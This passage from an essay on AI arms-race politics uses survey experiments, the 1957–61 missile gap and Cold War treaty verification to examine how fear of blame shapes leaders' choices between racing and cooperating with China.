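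The trust threshold can show how much this matters. Suppose, as before, that misplaced trust would do the country 60 units of harm and misplaced suspicion 40, so that the country's threshold is 0.60. Suppose also that voters never discover that a race was needless. A dove who cooperates loses 40 units of support if China cheats and 10 if it complies, while a hawk who cooperates loses 15 if China cheats and gains 5 if it complies. These support figures are invented, but they follow the pattern of the results. If p is the probability that China complies and the president weighs support equally with harm to the country, the dove's expected loss is 100(1 − p) + 10p from cooperating and 40p from racing. Cooperating is therefore better for the dove when p is above 100/130, or about 0.77. The hawk's threshold is 75/120, or about 0.63, which is close to the country's own. A dove who cared only about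 support would never cooperate, because cooperating loses support even if China complies.

Real doves care about more than support, and they probably rate China's chances of complying higher than hawks do, so a dove might still be the one to sign.

Mattes and Weeks compared conciliation only with the status quo, so they did not measure blame for racing. When President Richards kept to the status quo, he sent no extra troops and no arms race followed. Respondents never read that China would have welcomed a friendlier policy. They might have disliked a needless build-up at least as much as a failed gesture. When Richards did make a conciliatory gesture, he gave something up without asking China for anything in return. An AI agreement that bound both countries would probably be easier to defend.

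The 35 points are the gap between a dove who made a conciliatory gesture and a dove who did not. The gesture may have angered voters, or standing firm may have pleasantly surprised those who expected a dove to give way. Either way, doves gain more than hawks by refusing to conciliate. If the same is true of AI, a dovish president has a stronger political reason to keep racing than a hawkish one.

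### Why a hawk's support is better evidence

Mattes and Weeks found that hawks had this advantage because voters had more confidence in a reconciliation when a hawk pursued it and were more likely to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate. The usual example of such a hawk is Richard Nixon, who had built his career on opposing communism and then visited communist China as president in 1972.

In *When Does it Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, the economists Cukierman and Tommasi (1995) offer an explanation for the greater confidence. Leaders usually know more than voters about what a policy will achieve, because they have specialist advisers and intelligence services. Voters have to guess what the leader knows from what the leader proposes. When a dove proposes concessions, voters cannot tell whether the facts favour concessions or the dove simply likes them. A hawk dislikes concessions, so when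 a hawk proposes them, voters can infer that the facts strongly favour them.

In one version of the model, the facts can favour concessions, the status quo or a harder line. Suppose the probabilities are 20, 60 and 20 percent. A hawk proposes concessions only when the facts favour them, so a hawk's proposal makes voters certain that concessions are right. A dove proposes concessions when the facts favour either concessions or the status quo, so a dove's proposal rules out only the case for a harder line. It raises the probability that concessions are right from 20 percent to 20/(20 + 60), or 25 percent. Cukierman and Tommasi assume that the facts favour concessions less than a third of the time, so a dove's proposal can never persuade voters that concessions are more likely to be right than wrong.

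Real leaders are less predictable than this. Imagine 100 possible AI agreements with China, of which 40 are sound, and a voter who cannot tell which they are. The voter expects a hawkish president to sign half of the sound agreements and 5 percent of the unsound ones, and a dovish president to sign 95 percent of the sound ones and 60 percent of the unsound ones:

| President | Sound agreements signed | Unsound agreements signed | Chance that a signed agreement is sound |
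|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | 20 | 3 | 87% |
| **Dove** | 38 | 36 | 51% |

A voter who wanted to be at least 60 percent sure that an agreement was good for the country would support one that the hawk had signed and oppose the same text from the dove. This is a reasonable use of limited information and requires no prejudice against doves. But the hawk's signature is informative only because the hawk rejects so many agreements, including 20 that would have been good for the country.

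By the same logic, voters have more reason to believe a dove than a hawk who insists that a race is necessary. The dove in this example refuses two sound agreements and 24 unsound ones, so a voter who sees a dove refuse should put the chance that the agreement was sound at 8 percent. After a hawk's refusal, the chance is 26 percent. A dove who raced a harmless rival would therefore have a good chance of escaping blame, which adds to the dove's reasons for racing.

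In Cukierman and Tommasi's model of elections, hawks do not have the advantage with every policy. Leaders are more likely to carry out moderate policies that fit their party's ideology, while extreme policies more often come from the party that would normally oppose them. Their examples come from economics as well as war, and include Carlos Menem, a president from Argentina's populist Peronist party, who moved the country towards free markets after a more centrist predecessor had tried privatisation with little success. Applied to AI, the model suggests that a dove could set up an incident channel without much trouble, but that a mutual pause in training would be easier for a hawk.

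Voters can also learn from what the rival does. Schultz (2005), in *The Politics of Risking Peace*, models two states that do not know each other's preferences and try to find out over two periods whether mutual cooperation is possible. If China kept to a small agreement on joint testing, American voters would have some evidence about China that did not depend on who was president, so they would need to rely less on the president's reputation when judging a larger agreement.

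Schultz also explains why voters see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate. As Goldfien recounts it, diplomacy moves the leader of a hawkish party towards the political centre, where the typical voter is. That gives hawks a self-interested reason to seek agreements, which the simple version of the theory leaves out. If voters suspect that a hawk wants the popularity that comes with a successful deal, the hawk's signature is weaker evidence that the deal is sound. If the hawk in the example signed 30 percent of unsound agreements instead of 5 percent, the chance that a signed agreement was sound would fall from 87 to 53 percent, almost as low as for the dove.

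### Doubts about the hawk's advantage

Mattes and Weeks thought that Trump's hawkish reputation might help him make peace with North Korea. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) questioned this in *No, Trump can’t count on a hawk’s advantage in making peace*, published on the same site the same day. They accepted that voters penalise hawks less for peace gestures, but argued that a hawk must also be moderate enough to make concessions, as Nixon was when he accepted Beijing's position that Taiwan and the mainland were one China. Trump had threatened North Korea with "fire and fury" and had just announced that the United States would leave the nuclear agreement with Iran, so Kim had reason to wonder whether Trump would keep a promise.

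Kreps and colleagues also doubted that American voters would reward Trump for a success. Large and lasting rises in a president's popularity usually need support from the other party's voters, and many Democrats might reject any deal because it was Trump's. Voters might also forget the deal. President Obama's approval rose for only a few weeks after American forces killed Osama bin Laden.

Party loyalty can also help a hawk. Republicans in Congress who would attack a Democratic president's deal as too soft are likely to support a Republican's, and Democrats have less reason to oppose it. Mattes and Weeks assigned the president's party at random, separately from his reputation, and their respondents did not hear opposition politicians attack him. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of reputation but leaves out much of what would happen to a real agreement. Kreps and colleagues found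 that doves can also get arms control treaties ratified, but have to concede more in side deals.

Evidence from real leaders' popularity conflicts with the experiment. Gillespie, in *The Dove's Advantage*, examined approval ratings for 128 leaders in 31 countries between 1975 and 2018 and found no hawk's advantage. Leaders of every ideology became more popular as their foreign policy became more compromising. The results may differ because leaders choose when to compromise. Doves who waited until they were well ahead in the polls, for example, would appear to suffer no penalty. The experiment may also exaggerate the advantage, because respondents knew little about President Richards beyond his party and reputation, whereas real voters know their president well and have other things to judge him on. Finally, Gillespie's sample covers foreign policy in general, and compromise with an ally or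 a minor opponent may be popular even where compromise with China is not.

A leader also has to persuade the rival's public, and a hawkish reputation may make that harder. Goldfien cites research suggesting that foreign governments and publics may prefer doves as partners because doves are sincerely committed to diplomacy. People at home take a hawk's gesture as a sign that circumstances must justify it, but people in the rival country have more reason to suspect a trick. If a Chinese leader known for aggression offered to open a data centre to inspectors, many Americans would probably wonder what he was hiding. They might believe the same offer from a leader who had long argued for cooperation. An American hawk who could easily win support at home for an AI agreement might therefore have more trouble getting China to take the offer seriously.

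### Leaders who face no voters

Every explanation of the hawk's advantage so far centers on voters. But Goldfien points out that most international rivalries include at least one leader whom voters cannot remove. He describes a trade-off between credibility and motivation. Hawks have the credibility to persuade people at home to accept peace but often do not want it, while doves want peace but have trouble persuading people to accept it. Credibility matters more when a leader depends on voters, and motivation when a leader does not.

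Foreign leaders should consider this when choosing whom to deal with. An elected hawk is a good partner because voters will accept what the hawk signs, which is why Mao Zedong told Nixon that he "preferred rightists." An unelected dove is also a good partner, because the dove wants an agreement and can carry it out. Goldfien therefore predicts that hawks are best placed to make peace in democracies and doves in autocracies, and that a democratic hawk and an autocratic dove make an especially promising pair.

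He tests the prediction on two reconciliations. At the end of the Cold War, approval of Ronald Reagan's Soviet policy surged when he began to engage with Moscow, whereas approval of Jimmy Carter's had fallen when he sought cooperation. Gorbachev, who was unelected, showed little sign of worrying about Soviet public opinion when he replaced his hawkish foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000. Nixon met Gorbachev in 1986 and encouraged him to deal with Reagan instead of waiting for a more dovish president. Reagan saw Gorbachev as a new type of Soviet leader who might make practical agreements. Gorbachev, for his part, wrote after Reagan's death that the most important thing about him was that he had Americans' trust.

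The other case is the peace between Egypt and Israel, under which Israel returned the Sinai. Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, was so well known as a hard-liner that many Israelis concluded there must be no alternative to his concessions. 75 percent of Israelis supported the agreement just before parliament voted on it. Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president, kept pursuing peace when several of his foreign ministers resigned, and security men broke up student protests against his visit to Jerusalem. Two years before Begin's election, Sadat had complained that Israel lacked a leader who could guide its public.

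Goldfien chose these cases because they differ in other ways that might explain peace. Egypt and Israel were neighbours in a dispute over territory, and the United States and the Soviet Union were not. Soviet power was declining relative to America's, while Egypt had been catching up with Israel. Because the leaders behaved similarly in both cases, geography and the balance of power are less likely to explain the outcome. But both cases paired an elected hawk with an unelected dove and ended in peace, so they show how such a pair can succeed, but not how often it does or whether other pairs do worse.

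Scholars also disagree about whether Sadat was a hawk. Cukierman and Tommasi list him as one, with Begin and Nixon, and he launched a surprise attack on Israel in 1973. Goldfien calls him a dove because of what he said and did early in his presidency. At his predecessor's funeral in 1970, for example, Sadat told an American official that all he wanted was peace, and a few months later he surprised American diplomats with a detailed proposal for an accord. Judging Sadat by his early record is better than judging him by the peace he eventually made, but it still leaves Goldfien with only one undisputed autocratic dove. Nixon's visit to China fits the prediction only in part, since Mao had fought the United States in Korea and is hard to describe as a dove. Goldfien claims only that autocratic hawks make peace less reliably, not that they never do.

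Leaders who face no voters may still fear colleagues, generals or party officials. Goldfien responds that such people usually know as much about foreign affairs as the leader does, so they learn little from a hawk's support for an agreement. That is a good reason to expect hawks to have no advantage with them, but they can still remove a leader whose concessions they oppose. Islamist soldiers assassinated Sadat in 1981, partly over the peace with Israel. Soviet hard-liners attempted a coup against Gorbachev in 1991, though mainly over his plans for the Soviet Union.

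### What Xi Jinping risks by making concessions

Voters cannot remove China's leader, Xi Jinping, for wrongly trusting the United States, because he does not face competitive elections. Much less is known about other ways a concession might hurt him. Goldfien suggests that ending the West's rivalries with China and Russia may take a relatively hawkish Western leader, and that dovish leaders in Beijing or Moscow could matter just as much, but he presents no evidence about Xi.

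The public might still influence Xi if he feared protests or wanted to be seen as defending the nation. Gueorguiev, in *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion*, notes that commentators often mention rising nationalism in China, but that censorship and restrictions on polling make it hard for outsiders to study. Many scholars also doubt that public opinion influences Chinese policy much, which is another reason they have studied it little. Existing surveys have not found uniformly hawkish views. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* reports that few Chinese people see the United States as a friend, although its title suggests that they do not much want confrontation.

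This leaves the two governments with unequal knowledge. Chinese officials can read American polls and judge whether a president could defend an AI agreement at home. American officials know much less about Xi's domestic position. If he rejected a limit because "the Chinese people would never accept it", they would have trouble telling whether that was a real constraint or a bargaining tactic.

Evidence about China's elite is also ambiguous. China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and Xi began a third term as party leader in 2022. Both events suggest that his colleagues have little power to remove him. But a leader who feared his colleagues would also have reason to tighten his control, and opponents within the party would have reason to hide their views.

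If Goldfien's theory applies to China, Xi's own views should matter more than his public's, and a Xi who wanted an AI agreement could accept one at less political risk than an American president. The theory doesn't imply that he wants one, since a hawkish autocrat is also free of voters and has no particular reason to use that freedom for peace. A Chinese refusal would be poor evidence of blame asymmetry, because it could come from hawkish beliefs, fear of the elite or a reasonable judgment that the United States would cheat.

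Kai Quek and Mark Bell, whose work is listed on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, ran parallel survey experiments on the security dilemma in the United States and China, so researchers can put the same hypothetical choices to both publics. A Chinese version of Mattes and Weeks's experiment could test whether citizens would disapprove of a leader who made a concession to Washington, provided that respondents felt safe enough to criticise even a fictional leader. The experiment could not establish whether Xi pays attention to such disapproval. Historians would need records of what he and his colleagues said when they considered a concession, and the party keeps those secret.

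## The missile gap of 1957 to 1961

American records are easier to get than Chinese ones. The CIA has released about 200 documents on the missile gap, the Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) that Americans feared between 1957 and 1961. The lead did not exist, but President Eisenhower's critics, including his successor, John F. Kennedy, accused him of ignoring it.

The dispute was about how many missiles to build rather than whether to sign an agreement, so the two errors take a slightly different form. A president could underestimate the Soviet force and build too few missiles, which, like misplaced trust, might end in defeat. Overestimating it and building too many might fuel a needless arms race, as misplaced suspicion might.

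### How the estimates rose and fell

The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In November a panel first chaired by Rowan Gaither gave Eisenhower a secret report on the danger of nuclear attack. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's summary in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the panel feared that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy so much of America's nuclear force in a surprise attack that the country could not retaliate in strength.

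The same month, American intelligence agencies estimated, without solid evidence, that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. Kaplan, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, traces the number to an earlier scare about bombers. The Air Force had predicted about 500 long-range Soviet bombers, assuming that a Moscow factory built them in batches of ten. CIA economists studied the numbers on the planes' tails and found batches of five. The agencies dropped the bomber forecast, but they still believed that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy America's nuclear forces, so they concluded that it must be building missiles instead and kept the figure of 500.

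Later estimates counted missiles on launchers, ready to fire. The figures in this table come from Bird and Bird, from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and from the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961):

| Date of estimate | Mid-1961: main estimate | Mid-1961: Air Force | Mid-1963: main estimate | Mid-1963: Air Force |
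|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | 75–125 | About 250 |
| **Actual number** | **4** | | **91** | |

The main August 1960 estimate is the CIA's, and the estimate of 10 to 25 launchers is for September 1961 itself. The Army and Navy were closer to the truth than the CIA, predicting in August 1960 that there would be 50 launchers by mid-1961 and 200 by mid-1963.

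There were early signs that the forecasts were too high. By August 1958 the Soviet Union had tested only six ICBMs, but the American company Convair thought a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready for use. One CIA analyst later estimated that a force of the predicted size would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen evidence of such an effort. But American spy planes had not photographed much of the country, so the missiles might have been in the areas they had missed.

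### What Eisenhower could not say

Eisenhower doubted the gap from the start. In 1958 he asked an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had become of the bomber gap, and Goodpaster reported that the forecasts had relied on false assumptions, including a second factory that the Soviets never built. That August, Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat who hoped to become president, told Eisenhower that the intelligence agencies were misleading him. Symington got his briefing from Thomas Lanphier, his former assistant, who now worked for Convair, the maker of America's Atlas ICBM. Both men stood to gain if the Soviet threat seemed larger, which makes this a clear case of what Colaresi calls rivalry outbidding.

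Eisenhower replied that Symington's sources could not know everything. He did not mention the U-2, a spy plane that had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956, because nobody in Congress knew it existed. The plane was no longer secret by the autumn of 1960, because Soviet forces had shot one down in May and captured the pilot. Eisenhower still had difficulty then, mainly because the photographs could not settle whether there was a missile gap. He had also prolonged the uncertainty by suspending the flights for sixteen months, partly because of Soviet protests and hopes for arms control.

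Officials who lowered the estimates came under attack too. In January 1960 Thomas Gates, the defense secretary, said there was no gap, because analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. At a Senate hearing he chaired a week later, Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the basis for the estimates had changed. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, said his agency had more evidence, but the senators were sceptical. Dulles came away angry and ordered a more intensive search for Soviet missiles. The U-2 that the Soviets later shot down was looking for missile sites.

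Kennedy had campaigned on the gap in his 1958 Senate race and did so again when he ran for president. He complained of "penny-pinching budget cutbacks" and argued that the country should "err on the side of security" because nobody could be certain it was secure. The same reasoning favors a sensitive smoke alarm. It can justify building more missiles than the evidence suggests are necessary, but not saying that the gap exists. Yet Kennedy also told voters, "We are facing a gap on which we are gambling with our survival", a line Reeves quotes in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*. He may have believed it, and historians still debate how much officials had told him.

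### How satellites settled the question

In August 1960 America's first successful spy satellite produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights combined. The following spring Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, said the gap was a hoax by the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. By September 1961 American analysts thought they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and they had found five confirmed or possible missile complexes.

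That was persuasive because 150 Soviet launchers, built in groups of eight, would have made up about 19 complexes. By a rough calculation, a search of half the likely sites, chosen at random, would have found five or fewer of them only about 3 percent of the time. The September estimate concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better model.

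The United States had probably been ahead in missiles since 1959, and its lead in nuclear weapons overall was much larger. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the United States had around 6,000 strategic warheads in 1961 and the Soviet Union had around 300.

### Who paid for being wrong

The Republicans lost the White House after two years of accusations that they had let the Soviets get ahead. Eisenhower could not run again, so any penalty fell on his vice president, Richard Nixon. Kennedy won the popular vote by only about 0.2 percentage points, so the missile gap could have decided the election, but so could the economy, Kennedy's religion or the televised debates. The result therefore cannot show how much voters punished complacency, though it is clearer that Eisenhower was attacked for an error he had not made.

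The people who had overstated the threat suffered little for it. A few weeks after taking office, McNamara told reporters, in what he thought was a private conversation, that there was a gap but that it favoured the United States. Newspapers reported it at once. Republicans asked, perhaps jokingly, for the election to be rerun, and Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* treated the story as the new administration's first embarrassment. Kennedy was furious about the headline, but he kept his popularity and his job. In a later conversation that Kennedy secretly recorded, McNamara said the myth had done the nation great harm, and Kennedy joked that he had helped spread it.

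The public learned the truth within a year, so voters' ignorance cannot explain why the penalty was so small. One likely reason is that the correction was good news. Americans were safer than they had thought, and nobody could point to a victim of the exaggeration. Kennedy could also say that he had relied on official estimates. But he made the claim as a senator, so the episode is better evidence about a challenger's incentives than about those of a leader who has started a needless race.

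### A thousand missiles

Kennedy's decision on how many missiles to build is better evidence about leaders, because he made it after his advisers knew the Soviet force was small. In Kaplan's account at the JFK Library, the White House wanted 600 Minuteman ICBMs, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted 2,000, and the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and missiles, wanted 10,000. McNamara chose 1,000. When Kennedy asked why, McNamara replied, "That's all I can get the Chiefs down to." If the account is accurate, political pressure raised the total from the 600 missiles the White House thought necessary to 1,000, an increase of two-thirds.

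By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers, 656 launchers on 41 Polaris submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. In *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) said that 400 one-megaton weapons would be enough to destroy a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. He wanted more because a surprise attack would destroy some of them, and he thought planners had to assume the "worst plausible case".

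The missile gap explains only part of the build-up. Eisenhower's administration had begun the missile programmes, and McNamara preferred missiles to bombers because they were faster and no defence could stop them. The historian Timothy Naftali told the same JFK Library audience that Kennedy was also warned that the Soviets might start a major programme and overtake the United States in four years. Acting on that warning could have been a sensible precaution or a response to fear of blame, and either motive could have led to the same 1,000 missiles. Kaplan's story is also about generals rather than voters. McNamara was already cancelling many of the generals' other programmes and may have had to give them something in return.

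The two presidents' behaviour fits the prediction that leaders fear blame more when they face another election. Eisenhower resisted the alarm in his final term, while Kennedy, who faced re-election, built more missiles than he seems to have wanted. But Eisenhower was also a famous general, which made it harder to call him weak, and two presidents are too few to test the prediction.

### How the Soviet Union responded

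According to Naftali, Soviet records show that Khrushchev was bluffing and feared an American attack. In late 1959 he decided to cut conventional forces, fund missiles that would take years to develop, and spend more on consumers. His boasts were meant to hide Soviet weakness in the meantime, but they encouraged the United States to build more weapons.

Kennedy's administration exposed Khrushchev's bluff in a public speech by McNamara's deputy. Naftali found no sign that anyone had suggested telling Khrushchev privately that the United States knew the truth, although Kennedy had a secret channel to him. Naftali thinks the exposure left Khrushchev so insecure that he put pressure on the United States around the world, which led to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Another historian on the panel, John Prados, thought an American arms control initiative in 1961 or 1962 might have succeeded.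 Naftali disagreed, because Kennedy had secretly offered better terms for a nuclear test ban and Khrushchev had turned them down.

The Soviet Union then built a large missile force. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* concedes that estimates in the 1960s underestimated how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missiles. Those underestimates strengthened the case for the Team B exercise of 1976, in which outside experts reassessed Soviet intentions. Some scholars think the American build-up provoked the Soviet one, while others think the Soviets would have built the missiles anyway. Penkovskiy had warned in 1961 that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles, so the American build-up may have been only partly unnecessary.

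### Interests and honest mistakes

Competition for money and beliefs about Soviet aims can explain why the estimates were too high, without any fear of blame. The Air Force, which would get the money for new missiles and bombers, gave the highest figures, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Kaplan thinks both sides had ulterior motives. The Air Force's allies in industry and Congress then had reasons to repeat its figures. The CIA would not get money for missiles, but it still predicted 150 launchers when there would be four. Kaplan thinks this was because its analysts, too, were convinced that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to disarm the United States, and a force of a few dozen missiles made no sense to them.

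McNamara, who had good reason to resent the Air Force's estimate, said it was an honest misreading of very limited information. David (2020) notes that American intelligence had missed nearly every important Soviet breakthrough of the time, including the first ICBM tests and Sputnik. It was reasonable to be more alert after such surprises. But uncertainty alone should have produced a wide range, from almost no missiles to several hundred. The February 1960 estimate for mid-1961 ranged only from 140 to 200, which suggests overconfidence as well as caution.

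### Counting missiles and measuring AI

A president today could face the same problem over AI that Eisenhower faced over missiles. Satellites can photograph a Chinese data centre, but they cannot show which model is training inside it. If secret intelligence showed that the United States was safely ahead, the president might be unable to publish it, and sceptical voters would have only a politician's word for the lead. Companies that want contracts or lighter regulation would have reason to publicise more alarming estimates, as Convair's representative did.

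But no photograph could settle an argument about which country is ahead in AI the way satellite images settled the argument about the missile gap. Everyone agreed on what an ICBM launcher was, so they could agree that four was fewer than 150. People who agree on all the facts about two AI models can still disagree about which country is ahead, because one model may be better at writing software and the other cheaper to run. Americans do know more about Chinese AI than they did about Soviet missiles, since anyone can test a model once its developer has released it. The uncertainty is mostly about models that are still secret.

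Private companies also make an AI race harder to stop. Convair built missiles because the government ordered them, so Kennedy could limit the force by ordering fewer. AI companies compete for private customers as well, so they would keep building better models even if a president announced that China was far behind. Many of those models would be useful in medicine or business, while an unnecessary Minuteman missile had no other use. Voters would therefore find it harder to tell whether an AI race had been needless, and might have less reason to mind if it had.

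## Verification as political cover, from nuclear treaties to AI

The satellites that disproved the missile gap later made arms control easier. Soviet leaders objected to on-site inspections for much of the Cold War, which held up agreements, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles in the early 1970s, each checked on the other from outside with satellites, seismographs and intelligence gathering, which diplomats call national technical means.

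A president who agreed to limit AI would want checks too, both to learn whether China was complying and for political cover. Political cover is anything that lets a leader cooperate with less blame if the cooperation fails. If China cheated despite inspections, the president could at least tell voters that the country had not relied on China's word.

### How checks change the president's decision

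Take again the president who would face 90 units of blame for misplaced trust and 10 for misplaced suspicion, when the two errors would do the country 60 and 40 units of harm. The country should cooperate if China is more than 60 percent likely to comply, but the president will cooperate only above 75 percent. Suppose the president puts the chance at 70 percent and therefore races. Verification could alter the example in three ways:

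| Effect of verification | Change in the example | Country's threshold | President's threshold | President's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | No change | 0.60 | 0.75 | Race |
| **China is less likely to cheat** | Chance of compliance rises from 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 | Cooperate |
| **Cheating comes to light sooner** | Harm of misplaced trust falls from 60 to 30 | 0.43 | 0.71 | Race |
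| **Voters see that the president took care** | Blame for misplaced trust falls from 90 to 40 | 0.60 | 0.67 | Cooperate |

A government that expects inspectors to catch it has less to gain from cheating. If it cheats anyway, early discovery means the United States could resume racing after a few months instead of two years. In this example, early discovery isn't quite enough, because the president still fears all 90 units of blame.

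Political cover leaves the agreement as risky as before. It helps the country in this example because the president was too suspicious to begin with. But if inspections reduced the blame for misplaced trust to 5 units, the president's threshold would fall to 0.57, below the country's 0.60, and the president might sign an agreement that the country should refuse. That could happen if inspections reassured voters much more than they constrained China.

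### SALT II and the lost listening posts

President Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in June 1979. Its framework capped each side at 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The treaty needed votes from two-thirds of the Senate.

Verification looked like the treaty's weak point. Earlier that year the CIA had lost two listening posts in Iran that monitored Soviet missile tests, and The Press (1979) reported that the agency's director thought it would take five years to make up for them. Joseph Biden, then a senator, predicted in Time's *Spies in the Sky* that verification would be "the cutting issue". Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact* counted 50 senators for the treaty or leaning that way, 30 against or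 leaning against, and 20 undecided. Carter therefore needed 17 of the 20 to reach a two-thirds majority. John Glenn, who broadly supported the treaty, said he would oppose it unless he was sure that the United States could verify Soviet compliance.

By late July, senators' worries about verification were fading. *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate* (Marsh, 1979) reported that Barry Goldwater, a leading Republican hawk, had read a 14-volume study of the problem and now thought the treaty could be verified, though he still intended to vote against it. Other senators had turned to demanding more money for defence.

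In its *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (October 1979), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence cited the missile gap as a reason for caution and did not promise absolute certainty. The committee thought the United States could monitor most limits on the number of weapons with high or fairly high confidence. Limits on the quality of weapons were harder to monitor, and confidence was low for a few provisions. But the committee found that the treaty would make Soviet forces easier to monitor, because without it the Soviet Union could hide them however it liked. The White House said in a statement, reproduced by the American Presidency Project, that the report had "satisfactorily resolved" the issue.

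The Senate never voted on the treaty. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late December, and on January 3, 1980, Carter asked the Senate to delay consideration. People disagree about whether the treaty could have passed before the invasion. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz 2018) cites the political scientist Dan Caldwell's view that it would have passed in the middle or end of August. General Edward Rowny, who resigned from the negotiating team just before the signing, recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny* that it had only about 55 votes and had been "dead in the water" for months before the invasion. Rowny opposed the treaty and may have underrated its chances, but Caldwell also thinks they had worsened well before December.

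One reason was a dispute that began in late August over a Soviet brigade in Cuba. American intelligence seemed to have overlooked the brigade, so senators again questioned whether the intelligence agencies could monitor Soviet missiles. Even careful work on verification gave Carter only fragile cover, because a dispute unrelated to the treaty's limits could weaken it.

### The INF Treaty and "trust, but verify"

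President Reagan had much less trouble with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. The treaty let each country's inspectors visit the other's missile sites. Reagan defended it with a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify", which he repeated so often that Gorbachev teased him. The Senate approved the treaty 93 to 5.

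It is tempting to give the inspections most of the credit. But Reagan was also a famous hawk, and relations with Gorbachev were improving. The Senate's treatment of other treaties, which Kreps and colleagues describe, suggests that inspections mattered less than the proverb implies:

| Treaty | President's reputation | Main means of verification | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SALT II (1979)** | Dove | Satellites and listening posts | None |
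| **INF (1987)** | Hawk | On-site inspections | 93–5 |
| **SORT (2002)** | Hawk | Inspections under an older treaty | Unanimous |
| **New START (2010)** | Dove | New on-site inspections | 71–26 |

SORT, which President George W. Bush signed with Russia, had so little verification of its own that Senator John Kerry called it flimsy, yet the Senate approved it with no votes against. President Obama's New START had a full set of inspections and narrowly won the two-thirds majority it needed.

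Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The scores combine six features, including the number of verification methods, how much access inspectors had and whether inspections were automatic. New START scored 57 and the INF Treaty 54, yet New START got 22 fewer votes in the Senate. The researchers chose the weight of each feature, so a three-point gap means little, but New START's verification was clearly not the weaker of the two.

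Wan and colleagues also found that a weapon's danger only partly explains how strong its verification is. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, scored just 19. They attribute the highest scores to political symmetry, since Washington and Moscow each had the means and motive to demand strict checks from the other. If they are right, strong verification exists partly because both governments wanted an agreement, so the INF Treaty's success is weak evidence that inspections create support.

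### The Iran deal

The 2015 agreement between Iran, the United States and five other powers scored 49, almost as high as the INF Treaty. *Assessing the Iran Deal*, a University of Maryland survey questionnaire, described the terms. Iran would cut the number of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, by two-thirds for ten years and allow permanent inspections of all its declared nuclear sites. Inspectors with evidence of suspicious activity could ask to visit any other site, including military bases. If Iran objected, a council of the signatories would decide by majority vote within 24 days.

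Many Americans supported a nuclear deal with Iran but doubted it would work. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran nuclear talks* reported a March 2015 poll in which 59 percent supported a deal and the same share were not confident that it would keep Iran from developing nuclear weapons. Views of the inspections divided along party lines, and in July, Pew Research Center's *Iran Nuclear Agreement Meets With Public Skepticism* (2015) reported confidence in the monitoring specifically among Democrats. After considering detailed arguments for and against the deal, 55 percent of respondents in a University of Maryland survey said Congress should approve it.

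President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although inspectors had confirmed that Iran was complying. He called the deal one-sided, and other critics complained that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for terrorism. Inspections could address fears that Iran would cheat, but not the complaint that Obama had conceded too much. Even if China complied fully with an AI agreement, voters could similarly object that America had given up a lead for little in return. This resembles Mattes and Weeks's finding that a dove lost support even when China reciprocated.

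Despite his reputation as a hawk, Trump faced similar doubts when his administration reached an agreement with Iran in June 2026. In a poll of 2,519 adults, 37 percent thought the deal was better for Iran and 22 percent thought it was better for the United States, according to The Truth International's *US poll finds many Americans believe Iran benefited more from deal*. Most respondents still supported ending the conflict.

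Obama had not submitted the Iran deal to the Senate as a treaty, which made it easier for his successor to leave. Kreps and colleagues expect polarisation to tempt Democratic presidents to avoid ratification. But presidents can leave ratified treaties too. The United States announced its exit from the INF Treaty, citing Russian violations (Defense One, 2019). Two-thirds of the public, including most Republicans, wanted to stay in it, according to *Americans on Nuclear Weapons*.

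### What doves pay for hawks' support

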